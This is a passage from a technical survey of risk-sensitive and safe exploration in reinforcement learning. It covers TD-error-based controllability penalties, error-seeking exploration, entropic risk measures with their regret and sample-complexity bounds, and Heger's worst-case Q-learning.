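In the earlier table of risk measures, action A always gives a reward of 1, and B gives 2 with a 5% chance of −10. Action C, called the windfall action here to avoid confusion with controllability, gives 0.8 with a 5% chance of 12.8. Once the Q-values have settled, A has no TD error. B has an absolute error of 0.6 in 95% of tries and 11.4 in the rest, which averages 1.14. The windfall action has the same average because the absolute value discards the sign. At any w above 0.35, A ranks above the other two.

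Gehring and Precup chose the mean absolute error over the standard deviation because TD errors are noisy and a few outliers can dominate an estimate of variance. The choice is sensible for stable learning, but it also gives less weight to rare disasters, which are outliers too. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. The standard deviation is about 32, the mean absolute error is about 2, and the expected loss, which the Q-value already includes, is 1. For rare losses the mean absolute error is always about twice the expected loss, so penalizing it with weight w has roughly the effect of multiplying the loss by 1 + 2w. Rare windfalls get the same penalty, which outweighs the expected gain once w exceeds about 0.5.

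An action that always leads to disaster gets no lasting penalty from C. The first fall produces a large TD error, but the error shrinks as the Q-value approaches the true loss, and C rises back towards 0. Law's formula had a similar flaw, where a certain fall could appear safer than a possible one. The flaw does less harm here because the full loss stays in the Q-value without being rescaled.

### Entering the patch or being in it

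The first experiment used a grid of 18 by 18 cells with a fixed goal and several rectangular "slippery" patches. Every move goes where the agent intends, even from a slippery cell. A move from a normal cell earns −1, and a move from a slippery cell earns a random reward, uniform between −12 and 10. The mean of that random reward is also −1, so an agent that considers only the mean has no reason to go around a patch. The slippery reward's mean absolute deviation is a quarter of its range, 22/4 = 5.5.

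If the Q-values have settled and the agent makes no random moves, every move from a slippery cell has a controllability of −5.5. This penalty is the same in every direction, so it doesn't affect which way the agent moves once it is in the patch. The step into the patch starts from a normal cell, always earns −1 and leads to a cell of known value, so its TD error and its penalty are both 0. In this idealised case, the bonus therefore changes none of the agent's choices.

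Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each. An episode ended at the goal or after 150 steps, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. With the bonus, the agent learned faster than plain Sarsa and its returns varied less. The learned values were most stable at intermediate w, whatever the learning rate. A map of C showed the patches clearly.

The likely explanation is that the Q-values never settle at a fixed learning rate. Each random reward shifts the estimated value of the slippery cell, so the update for the step into that cell uses a slightly different value each time. For a single slippery cell with one exit and α = 0.1, the step in would have an average error of roughly 0.9, about a sixth of the penalty inside the cell. So the agent gets a weak warning at the edge, but only because its estimates are noisy. The warning would fade if the learning rate shrank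 as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires.

Gehring and Precup also give a version of the update that looks ahead, though they use it only in their second experiment:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\,\big(C(s,a) + |\delta| - \gamma_2\, C(s',a')\big)$$

Here γ₂ is a separate discount factor for controllability. Each action's penalty now includes part of the next action's penalty. The table shows the converged values at γ₂ = 0.9 for a route with three moves from slippery cells.

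| Move | One-step C | Look-ahead C |
|---|---|---|
| Last normal step before entering | 0 | −12.1 |
| Step into the patch | 0 | −13.4 |
| First move from a slippery cell | −5.5 | −14.9 |
| Second | −5.5 | −10.5 |
| Third, which leaves the patch | −5.5 | −5.5 |

If the way round adds two steps, the look-ahead agent takes it at any w above about 0.15, whereas the one-step agent walks straight in at every w. The look-ahead version also gives an agent already inside a reason to leave by the shortest route.

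A theorem that Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, proved for a fixed policy shows what the one-step version leaves out. When the agent's target is the full return, the theorem says that the variance v of the return from a state satisfies

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta^2 + \gamma^2\, v(s')\,\big]$$

The squared TD error captures only the first step's share of the variance, and the look-ahead term supplies the rest. Gehring and Precup write that controllability eventually reflects only the variance in the return, but the one-step version reflects only the first step's share. Their look-ahead version has the right structure but uses absolute values instead of squares, which makes it pessimistic. Without discounting, the three slippery moves add up to a penalty of 16.5, although the standard deviation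 of their total reward is 11. The errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up exactly to the variance, and a surprise on one move often offsets a surprise on another.

A change in the task can hide this problem. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) applied the idea to agents that choose among several learned sub-policies, using the negative of the squared TD error as controllability. In their four-room grid, the agent receives the random reward, uniform between −15 and 15, when it enters a slippery cell. This makes the step into the cell unpredictable, so a one-step measure is enough to detect it. Their agent visited the slippery cells less often than an agent without the penalty. It also took the doorway that avoided them, while the other agent used both doorways about equally.

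### Untried actions look perfectly predictable

An agent has no TD errors for an action it has never taken, so C keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the natural choice for a table, every untried action has the highest possible controllability. The penalty, which is meant to make the agent careful, can then make it choose an untried action over one it knows is worth taking. Suppose the agent has learned that B is worth 1.4 with an average error of 1.14, and the only alternative is an untried action with Q and C both at 0. With w = 2, B scores 1.4 − 2.28 = −0.88 and the untried action scores 0, so the agent chooses the untried action.

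Learning from the first accident is slow as well. Suppose the untried action leads to a fall with a reward of −1,000, and the learning rates are α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.01. After one fall, the Q-value is −100 and C is −10, so most of the deterrent comes from the ordinary Q-value unless w is large. For an action whose errors average 5.5, C takes about 69 tries to reach half its final value.

Starting C at a low value such as −10 would reverse the bias. The untried action in the example would score −20, so the agent would stay with B. This is the pessimism discussed earlier, and it could again keep a greedy agent from ever trying anything new. Choosing the starting value also requires some prior knowledge of how large the errors can be.

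Shared features reduce the problem somewhat. When C is a weighted sum of features, a bad surprise in one state lowers the controllability of the same action in similar states, including states the agent has not yet visited. But the agent still has to encounter the danger somewhere first. García and Fernández suggest adding a teacher, who would take over in unfamiliar states and whenever the learned risk passes a threshold. The teacher would handle the early steps, when C is uninformative, and C would later help keep the agent away from danger.

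### Two paths and a helicopter

In the second experiment, the agent could not fully observe where it was because several positions looked identical. It started at the left of a small maze and had to reach a goal at the right by one of two paths. The paths were the same length, with a penalty of 1 per step, but one contained a position with a unique appearance, so the agent could predict that position's value better. As Gehring and Precup expected, the bonus drew the agent to that path sooner than learning without it. The effect was strongest when the agent updated only one step at a time. It was smaller when the agent also passed each TD error back to earlier steps, which by itself helps with poor observability. A bonus weight of 0.5 worked better than 0, while a very large weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

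Neither path was more dangerous than the other, so this tests whether the bonus favours well-observed states, not whether it improves safety. The helicopter task comes closer to testing safety. A simulated helicopter has to hover over a point in random wind. Its state consists of twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. The agent sets each of four controls to one of four levels, which gives 256 actions. At each step it receives a penalty for the helicopter's distance from the point. It receives a further penalty if the helicopter crashes or drifts away, and this penalty is larger the earlier that happens.

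Gehring and Precup tuned the learning rates for plain Sarsa, used the same rates for the other versions, and ran each version 50 times. Although this tuning favoured plain Sarsa, both versions with the bonus kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer. With w = 50, the improvement during learning was drastic, but the final policy was suboptimal because the agent was too cautious and had not explored enough.

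Gehring and Precup attribute the improvement to two features of the task. First, a single bad action can cause a crash, while staying in the air takes many good ones, so a random action risks far more than it is likely to gain. Second, many sequences of actions lead back to the same state, so the agent can put off an uncertain action until it returns to that state knowing more. This would not work in a task where the agent cannot return to earlier states.

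With longer flights, the agent gets more experience from each start and presumably crashes less often per hour of flight. But it learned from crashes in a simulator, over many restarts, and the experiment measured flight time without limiting crashes, so all the evidence is about averages. Gehring and Precup also claim that controllability does not pollute the value function, but this fails for the Sarsa agents they tested, for the same reason as with Law's method.

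The right weight is hard to know in advance. Jain and colleagues found that only a narrow range of weights was useful in three Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a weight of 0.10 raised the average score from about 2,285 to 2,711. In Q*bert, a weight of 0.05 raised it from about 16,900 to 17,600, but 0.15 cut it to under 1,500 and 0.25 to about 300.

The weight could also change during learning. Gehring and Precup would lower it slowly so that the agent can move towards the optimal policy, whereas Jain and colleagues suggest starting it at 0, to support early exploration, and raising it later to keep the agent away from unsafe states. If accidents during learning are the concern, starting at 0 removes the protection when the agent knows least. But C isn't very informative at that point either, so less protection is lost than one might think.

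### The same signal with the opposite sign

A large TD error also shows where the agent still has something to learn. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) introduced QXplore, which seeks out large errors for this reason. It trains two Q-functions. The first learns from the task's reward, and the second receives the first's absolute TD error, |δ|, as its reward. The exploring policy, which comes from the second Q-function, maximises the discounted sum of these errors, so it heads for places where the first Q-function is wrong. The two policies share their data in a fixed proportion, and QXplore discards the exploring policy after training.

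Because the exploring policy learns its own Q-function, it looks ahead and finds routes to distant errors. This mattered, as the agent never found any reward when Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the TD error with the error of a function that predicts only the immediate reward.

QXplore's main test was a simulated running robot that earns nothing until it has moved five units forward, which takes several hundred actions. QXplore reached an average reward of 50 after 3,000 episodes and 300 after 10,000. The best of three earlier exploration methods reached 50 slightly sooner, after 2,580 episodes, but none reached 300. The earlier methods used a different base algorithm, which makes the comparison less clear. In a shared code base, QXplore did about as well on this task as random network distillation, a method that rewards unfamiliar states. It did much better on three robot-arm tasks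 where the goal changes from episode to episode, and on a task where the agent has to cross a zone of negative reward to reach a large positive one. Each result comes from five runs.

Late in training, the exploring policy often ran up to the line where the reward begins and stopped short, or jumped back and forth across it. This earned less reward but produced large TD errors. If the line were a cliff, such a policy would spend its time at the edge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their exploration "risky", in contrast to Gehring and Precup's safe exploration, and warn against using it without further constraints where failures have real consequences. They mention the signed error as a possible remedy, since it would reward only better-than-expected results. That variant solved the running task, but clearly less well.

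QXplore was hard to stabilise with some common types of policy. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) attributed this to three causes and proposed a remedy for each, in a method named Stable Error-seeking Exploration. One cause is that the reward-seeking policy learns little from the exploring policy's data if the two policies differ too much. At each step, the agent therefore draws one action from each policy and chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the larger estimated advantage. Another cause is that the TD errors change as the Q-function learns, so the exploring value function also receives the current Q-function's values at 16 learned probe points, which serve as a summary of the Q-function.

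The remaining problem is that a sum of absolute errors rewards long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever among errors of size 1 is worth 10, while reaching the goal for a single error of 5 ends the episode and is worth 5. The agent would avoid the very event it most needs to learn about. Griesbach and D'Eramo therefore let the exploring policy maximise the largest discounted error on its path instead of the sum:

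$$Q_{\text{explore}}(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big(|\delta|,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{explore}}(s',a')\big)$$

Wandering is now worth 1 and the goal 5.

Griesbach and D'Eramo added the method to two standard algorithms and tested it on eight control tasks, each with three kinds of reward, over 20 runs per variant and without retuning. With informative rewards, it did about as well as the base algorithms. With rewards only at the goal, it had some advantage. The improvement was largest where every action was penalized and only reaching the goal was rewarded, so that doing nothing was a local optimum. On the pendulum version of that task, the base algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) did not reach the goal in any run. A hopping robot did no better with the method, and removing the maximum rule from the weaker of the two combinations improved its results with sparse rewards. The method also roughly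 doubles the computation.

Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge a more basic limit, which is randomness in the rewards. The agent may learn the average reward of a step perfectly and still see a large TD error every time. In Gehring and Precup's grid, an error-seeking agent would find an average error of 5.5 in the slippery patches however long it trained, and could stay there with nothing left to learn. The same problem arises when choosing which past experiences to replay. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) shows that picking experiences by TD error over-samples noisy ones, and replaces the error with an estimate of how much information each experience would add.

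### Which sign to use

The TD error mixes model uncertainty with chance uncertainty, so an agent that seeks errors wastes time on noise, while one that avoids them stays away from things it has not learned yet. Gehring and Precup point out that the part of the penalty due to model uncertainty fades as the Q-values improve.

Whether an agent should seek or avoid prediction errors depends first on how much harm a bad surprise can do. In a game or a simulator that restarts after every failure, the agent loses only a few steps, so seeking errors is better if the rewards aren't too random. With a helicopter, one bad surprise can end the flight, so avoiding errors makes sense, provided the agent can reach a reasonable policy through states it already predicts well.

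It also depends on how noisy the environment is. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) showed this with a related signal in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents received no reward from the task, only a bonus or a penalty for reaching states that were improbable given the states seen so far. In a grid full of randomly moving butterflies, the agent that minimised surprise learned to catch them, because fewer butterflies make the scene more predictable. In a quiet maze, it stood still. The agent that maximised surprise found its way through the maze but caught no butterflies.

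Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose the sign of the bonus before each episode, picking whichever had moved the variety of its states further from that of a randomly acting agent. This selects the sign that gives the agent more control over its surroundings, which is not necessarily the safer one. For example, a robot that scattered objects across a quiet room would score well on this measure.

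Separating the two kinds of uncertainty removes the need for a single sign. PRIME, a method from Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, aims for

$$U(s,a) = \text{information gain} - \lambda \times \text{irreducible noise}$$

where the information gain is the part of the expected surprise about the next state that learning can remove. In unfamiliar regions the first term dominates and the agent explores. Once it understands a region, the gain falls to zero and only the penalty on noise is left, so the agent prefers calm transitions. Estimating the gain is the hard part. Furutanpey and Dustdar first considered the disagreement among several value networks, but the networks agreed almost completely, so the working version uses a bonus based on visit counts.

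Furutanpey and Dustdar test the method on small versions of the butterfly and maze grids and prove that the values converge as long as the bonus stays fixed between scheduled updates. They prove nothing about avoiding harm, and the formula has no term for harm. PRIME would also fail to detect the slippery patches in Gehring and Precup's grid, where the next state is certain and only the reward is random. At an untried cliff edge, the information gain is as high as anywhere else the agent hasn't been, so the bonus encourages a step that could be fatal to an agent that can't be restarted.

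## Entropic risk: one formula that gives a bonus or a penalty

PRIME uses two separate terms, one to reward ignorance and one to penalise noise. The entropic risk measure can do either job, depending on the sign of a single parameter β. For a random result X it is

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

When β is negative, exp(βX) is largest for the worst results, so they get the most weight in the average and pull the measure below the mean. A positive β gives the most weight to the best results instead, which pushes the measure above the mean.

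For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the formula reduces to something much simpler. The expectation multiplies exp(βx) by a bell curve with exponent −(x − m)²/2v. Completing the square rearranges the sum of the two exponents:

$$\beta x - \frac{(x-m)^2}{2v} \;=\; \beta m + \frac{\beta^2 v}{2} - \frac{(x-m-\beta v)^2}{2v}$$

The last term belongs to another bell curve, centred on m + βv, which integrates to 1. That leaves E[exp(βX)] = exp(βm + β²v/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

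$$\rho_\beta(X) = m + \frac{\beta}{2}\,v$$

A result with mean 5 and variance 4 therefore scores 6 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = −0.5. If the mean m is an action's estimated value Q, the score has the familiar form Q + wB, where the exploration bonus B is the variance and its weight w is β/2.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the same expression holds approximately for other distributions when β is close to 0. The approximation can be badly wrong when β is further from 0. The table shows the exact formula's values for the three actions from the earlier comparison of risk measures. Action A always gives a reward of 1, B usually gives 2 but sometimes −10, and the windfall action usually gives 0.8 but sometimes 12.8.

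| β | A | B | Windfall action | m + βv/2 for B and the windfall action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −7.0 | 0.85 | −2.0 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.95 | 9.80 | 4.8 |

B and the windfall action have the same variance, but the exact measure gives them different values. At β = −0.1, it ranks the windfall action first and B last, as most people would. At β = −1, even the windfall action falls below A, because the agent gives almost no weight to the rare payment of 12.8 and the usual payment of 0.8 is less than 1.

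### Seeking ignorance while avoiding chance

An agent can sensibly use a positive β for model uncertainty and a negative β for chance uncertainty. The positive β follows from the usual argument for optimism, because an agent that survives its mistakes can repeat the actions that turn out well and drop the rest. This advantage doesn't apply to chance uncertainty, since the agent faces the same gamble each time it repeats an action.

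Suppose an action's rewards have a variance of 4. After n tries, the agent's estimate of the mean has a variance of 4/n, which is model uncertainty, but the next reward still has a variance of 4 around the true mean. An agent with β = 1 that counts only model uncertainty gives the action a bonus of 2/n, or 0.02 after 100 tries. If its estimate mixes the two kinds of variance, the bonus is 2 + 2/n, which never falls below 2. The agent will then always prefer this action to one with a steady reward 1 higher than this action's mean. Reversing the sign of β would turn the bonus into a penalty and keep the agent away from untried actions, where the mixed variance is largest.

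### O'Donoghue's risk-seeking agent

O’Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, applied the positive sign to model uncertainty alone. The agent has the utility function

$$u_\tau(x) = \tau\,(e^{x/\tau} - 1)$$

which grows faster than x, so a chance of a high value counts for more than an equal chance of a low one. The sure amount with the same utility as an uncertain value X is τ log E[exp(X/τ)], which is the entropic risk measure with β = 1/τ. The expectation runs over what the agent believes about its environment, given the data so far. In the normal case the agent values X at its mean plus σ²/2τ, where σ² measures its uncertainty.

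The agent adds this bonus to the reward of every state and action and solves for long-run values, which O'Donoghue calls K-values. A K-value includes the bonuses from later steps, so the agent can plan a route to something it doesn't yet understand. It then uses a Boltzmann rule, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(K/τ). This resembles Law's rule with the sign of the risk term reversed, except that τ is both the temperature and the risk parameter, which Law set separately.

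O'Donoghue's agent learns τ instead of leaving it to the experimenter. The method treats learning as a game in which one player chooses the policy π to maximise the optimistic value J and the other chooses τ to minimise it:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\tau \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\pi}_{\tau}(s_1)\big]$$

Here s₁ is the initial state, and J also includes a reward of τ times the entropy of the policy, which favours randomness. J is large when τ is very small, because of the bonus σ²/(2τ), and when τ is very large, because of the entropy term. For a single decision with policy entropy 𝓗, the minimum is at τ = σ/√(2𝓗), where the bonus is σ√(𝓗/2). If the agent chooses evenly between two actions with σ = 1, then τ is 0.85 and the bonus is 0.59. Once more data reduces σ to 0.1, τ is 0.085 and the bonus is 0.059. Although β = 1/τ has risen tenfold, the agent explores less because there is less uncertainty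 to reward.

The regret result builds on K-learning, an earlier method of O'Donoghue's that required a model of the environment. Regret in one episode is at most the distance between the agent's policy and the best optimistic policy, plus the amount of optimism in the agent's values. The policy player reduces the distance, and the τ player reduces the optimism. If the agent solves the game exactly before each episode, its total regret over T steps is at most of order σ√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem assumes that the K-values are optimistic and that the squared uncertainty is inversely proportional to the number of visits. It bounds Bayesian regret, which is an average over possible worlds weighted by the agent's prior, so regret could be much larger in a world that is unlikely under that prior. If the policy network can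 only approximate the right policy, the bound gains a term proportional to T.

The practical algorithm, epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic (ERSAC), adjusts the policy and τ together in small gradient steps instead of solving the game exactly. O'Donoghue knows of no regret guarantee for it. ERSAC measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten networks that predict the reward.

The main test was DeepSea, a grid of depth L in which the agent drops one row per step and finds the reward only if it chooses "right" at every step. An agent that acts at random needs about 2^L episodes. An ordinary actor-critic, which trains one network to act and another to estimate values, solved depths only up to about 14 within 100,000 episodes. A version with a simple bonus proportional to σ reached about 50, as did Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method. ERSAC solved depths up to 100, and the number of episodes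 it needed grew roughly with the square of the depth. In a longer test at depth 250, it reached the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. Reusing stored experience made ERSAC about four times as data-efficient but slightly less reliable: at depth 100, it succeeded in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 99 without reuse. On 57 Atari games, ERSAC with stored experience matched the peak median score of a comparable actor-critic in about 55% as many frames.

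This use of risk makes exploration efficient but doesn't make it safe. The agent goes where it knows least, and neither the bonus nor the theorem depends on whether a mistake there can be undone. If the far corner of DeepSea contained a fatal trap instead of a reward, ERSAC would be much more likely than a random agent to reach it.

### Learning to be risk-averse

Fei and colleagues instead applied the entropic measure to chance variation in the total reward. Their agent plays episodes of H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The goal is to maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the total reward of an episode. With a negative β, the agent should learn a policy that rarely gets a very low total reward.

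This objective is convenient because exp(β(r + V)) equals exp(βr) times exp(βV), so the agent can still work backwards one step at a time:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \rho_\beta\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

Here h is the step within the episode, ρ_β is the entropic measure taken over the possible next states s′, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. Marthe (2026) proves in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* that entropic risk measures are the only continuous measures of the return that this kind of recursion can optimise exactly, which rules out CVaR applied to the total return.

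Fei and colleagues gave two algorithms, Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (RSVI) and Risk-Sensitive Q-learning (RSQ). RSVI first averages exp(β(r + V)) over all past visits to a state and action, which gives an estimate w. For a negative β, it then computes

$$Q_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\max\big\{e^{\beta(H-h+1)},\; w - b\big\}, \qquad b = c\,\big|e^{\beta H}-1\big|\sqrt{\frac{S\log(2SAT/\delta)}{N}}$$

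where N is the number of visits, c a constant and δ the permitted probability of failure. The maximum keeps the estimate from exceeding the reward still available in the episode. RSQ applies the same idea with a running update, so it doesn't need to store past data.

Subtracting b makes the agent less cautious, because with a negative β a smaller exponential means a higher value. At β = −1, an average w of 0.1 corresponds to a value of 2.3, and subtracting 0.05 from w raises the value to 3.0. The agent is averse to chance but optimistic about everything it doesn't know, and it gives every untried action the highest possible value.

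A rough calculation shows how much damage this permits. Suppose β = −1, H = 10, and b is 1/√N, which is smaller than the real bonus. Suppose also that an action at the start of the episode leads to a total reward of 9 with probability 0.95 and to nothing otherwise. Its entropic value is only about 3. But until N reaches about 400, b is larger than w, so the agent gives the action the maximum value of 10 and no alternative can score higher. In those 400 tries, the agent would end up with nothing about 20 times before the risk could lower the action's score.

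### The price of risk aversion

Fei and colleagues measure regret by the entropic objective and prove that every algorithm must sometimes incur a regret of at least order

$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H/2}-1}{|\beta|}\,\sqrt{T\log T}$$

once the number of episodes and H are large enough. With |β| = 1, the first factor is about 147 at H = 10 and about 22,000 at H = 20. In the risk-neutral case, regret grows only polynomially with H. The exponential factor isn't an effect of the units either, since the entropic value of an episode always lies between 0 and H.

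The exponential comes from rare failures. Suppose an episode returns 10 unless something goes wrong, in which case it returns 0. At β = −1, a good episode contributes exp(−10) to the average and a failure contributes 1, so one failure counts as much as 22,000 good episodes. A failure rate of one in 22,000 lowers the entropic value by 0.69 but lowers the mean by less than 0.0005. To estimate the entropic value accurately, an agent has to learn about failures this rare, and it needs about 66,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If a good episode returns 20, the corresponding failure rate is one in 485 million. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, Essakine and Vernade (2026) base their lower bound for negative β on failures about this rare. Positive β requires as many episodes, because the agent then has to find equally rare successes.

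A guarantee that regret grows slowly can offer no practical assurance for a long time, because the bound can exceed T. Total regret never exceeds T, even for an agent that learns nothing. If the hidden constant in the lower bound were 1, the expression would exceed T for the first 270,000 steps at H = 10 and for the first 11 billion at H = 20.

The upper bounds were far worse. For RSVI, Fei and colleagues proved a regret of at most order

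$$\lambda(|\beta|H^2)\,\sqrt{H^3S^2AT}, \qquad \lambda(u) = \frac{e^{3u}-1}{u}$$

and RSQ has the same exponential factor. At |β| = 1 and H = 10, λ is about 10¹²⁸. The two bounds agree that regret grows with the square root of T, but they left open whether the exponent had to contain H² or only H.

### A smaller bonus

The following year, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that H is enough. They multiply the recursion by β and exponentiate both sides:

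$$e^{\beta Q_h(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{\beta\,(r_h(s,a)+V_{h+1}(s'))}\big]$$

The equation has the same solution as before, but it makes errors easier to track. The earlier analysis converted exponentials back into values at every step. Each conversion could multiply the error by exp(|β|H), so the error could grow by a factor of exp(|β|H²) over H steps. Without these conversions, each step multiplies the error by only exp(βr) when β is positive. Since r is at most 1, the total factor over an episode is at most exp(βH).

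The equation also shows how large the bonus needs to be. From step h onward, the agent can earn at most H − h + 1 more reward, so for positive β the error in the exponential is at most about exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1. Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed multiplier |exp(βH) − 1| in the bonus with |exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1|, which shrinks as the episode goes on. They call this bonus doubly decaying because it also shrinks with the number of visits. At β = 1 and H = 10, the multiplier falls from about 22,000 at the first step to 1.7 at the last.

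For a risk-averse agent, the bonus hardly changes. At β = −1, the new multiplier falls only from almost 1 at the first step to 0.63 at the last, so the improvement must come mainly from the tighter analysis. The earlier example of 400 tries and 20 losses also applies to the new algorithm, because it concerns the first step, where the two bonuses are identical.

The improved Q-learning algorithm has a regret of at most order

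$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H}-1}{|\beta|H}\,\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

over K episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. At |β| = 1 and H = 10, the exponential factor is about 2,200. This is a huge improvement, but it is still exponential in H, as the lower bound requires.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A simulator that the agent can query for any state and action removes the problem of reaching rare states, but it doesn't remove the price. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studied this setting with a discount factor γ, applying the entropic measure afresh at each step. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows at least like exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), while the algorithm's guarantee had twice that exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more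 closely and removed the factor of two. To estimate Q-values to within ε, it needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2}\;e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.9 and |β| = 1, that is about 2.2 million times SA/ε², where the best risk-neutral bound gives 1,000 times SA/ε². With γ = 0.99 the exponential alone is about 10⁴³.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records causes no accidents while it learns. According to *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in the worst case in this setting too. The records would already have to include the rare failures.

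For an agent that learns by acting, Essakine and Vernade prove more precise bounds on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. For a small permitted error ε, both grow like SAH/ε² times exp(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. G can be much smaller than the episode length H. In a 20-step task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, the exponential factor at |β| = 1 is 2.7 instead of 485 million. Long episodes are therefore practical if G is small relative to 1/|β|. But the bounds cover only the number of episodes, so a catastrophic episode counts the same as any other.

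The exponential also causes numerical problems in neural networks. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained networks to predict exp(βQ) directly in a simple pole-balancing task. The predictions shrank almost to zero for negative β and exploded for positive β, and only one of four settings led to an optimal policy. When the network instead predicted the logarithm, with rescaled and clipped updates, all four settings led to one.

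Granados and Pacheco then tested their full algorithm on three simulated robots, adding random rewards with a mean of 0 in part of each robot's track. Like Gehring and Precup's slippery patches, these regions were unpredictable but no worse on average. The robots learned to spend little time there and earned about as much as those trained with other risk-averse methods. The algorithm has no regret guarantee. It explores by adding random noise to its actions, so its risk measure shapes the policy it learns but doesn't direct its exploration.

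Granados and Pacheco, and separately Marthe, found that a very negative β can stop the agent from reaching the goal, apparently for different reasons. In a 10 by 10 grid with a cliff, Granados and Pacheco's agent took a long detour at β = −1 and never arrived at β = −10, which they attribute to exploding value estimates. Marthe computed exact policies for a similar grid with a known model, so bad estimates played no part. The best policy took the safe route at β = −5. At β = −10 it avoided the cliff and did not try to reach the goal, because even a small chance of falling outweighed the reward for arriving. Law's objection about the cliff and the cheese therefore applies even when the agent has full knowledge of its environment.

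When the agent estimates the measure from samples, the errors tend to make actions look safer than they are. Marthe shows that for negative β the natural estimate, which replaces the expectation with an average over the samples, is too high on average. For example, action B has a true entropic value of −7.0 at β = −1, but its estimated value is 2 until the agent sees its first loss. Marthe's error bounds for a range of β also become exponentially weaker as the range extends to more negative values.

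The best β is hard to choose in advance because its value is hard to interpret. Marthe proposes computing the optimal policies for a range of β and picking the one that does best by a measure people understand, such as CVaR or the probability of a very bad result. In a small shop-inventory problem, the whole range produced only 18 different policies. The best one had about a 1 in 79,000 chance of earning less than a quarter of the optimal average profit, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for the risk-neutral policy. But the calculation needs the full transition model, which is also what made Law's agent safe from its first move.

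## Learning for the worst outcomes: Heger's Q-learning, iterated CVaR and Worst Path

As β becomes more negative, the entropic value of an action approaches the worst outcome the action can have. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, had already made the worst outcome the objective, so that the agent looks for the policy whose worst possible return is highest. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example with two policies. One has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. The second policy is better under the worst-case criterion because its worst return is 266 higher, although its expected return is 1 lower.

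Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), changes the update of ordinary Q-learning:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big)$$

The agent computes the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as in Q-learning. It then keeps the lower of this figure and the old estimate, without a learning rate or averaging. Since this update can only lower an estimate, every estimate has to start at least as high as the best return the agent could get.

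Action B from the earlier comparison usually gives 2 but has a 5% chance of giving −10. If its estimate starts at 20, the first reward of 2 lowers it to 2. It stays there for about 20 tries on average, until the first loss lowers it to −10, and no later reward can raise it. This is much faster than Gehring and Precup's controllability, which can take dozens of tries to register a danger. But a single faulty sensor reading would also lower the estimate permanently.

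García and Fernández describe the Q̂-value as essentially a lower bound on value. This is true once the agent has met the worst outcome of every action, because its return can then never fall below the estimate. During learning the estimates are too high, because they start high and fall only when the agent meets a worse outcome. Heger's agent therefore assumes the worst outcome it has seen will recur, but is optimistic about outcomes it hasn't seen.

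### Jumping off the cliff

Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning in a grid with a cliff and random slips. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and it learned to jump off the cliff from the start square.

The criterion makes this a rational choice. Suppose each step costs c, a fall costs F, and every route to the goal carries some chance of a fall. In the worst case, an agent that walks k steps and then falls pays

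$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) + \gamma^k F$$

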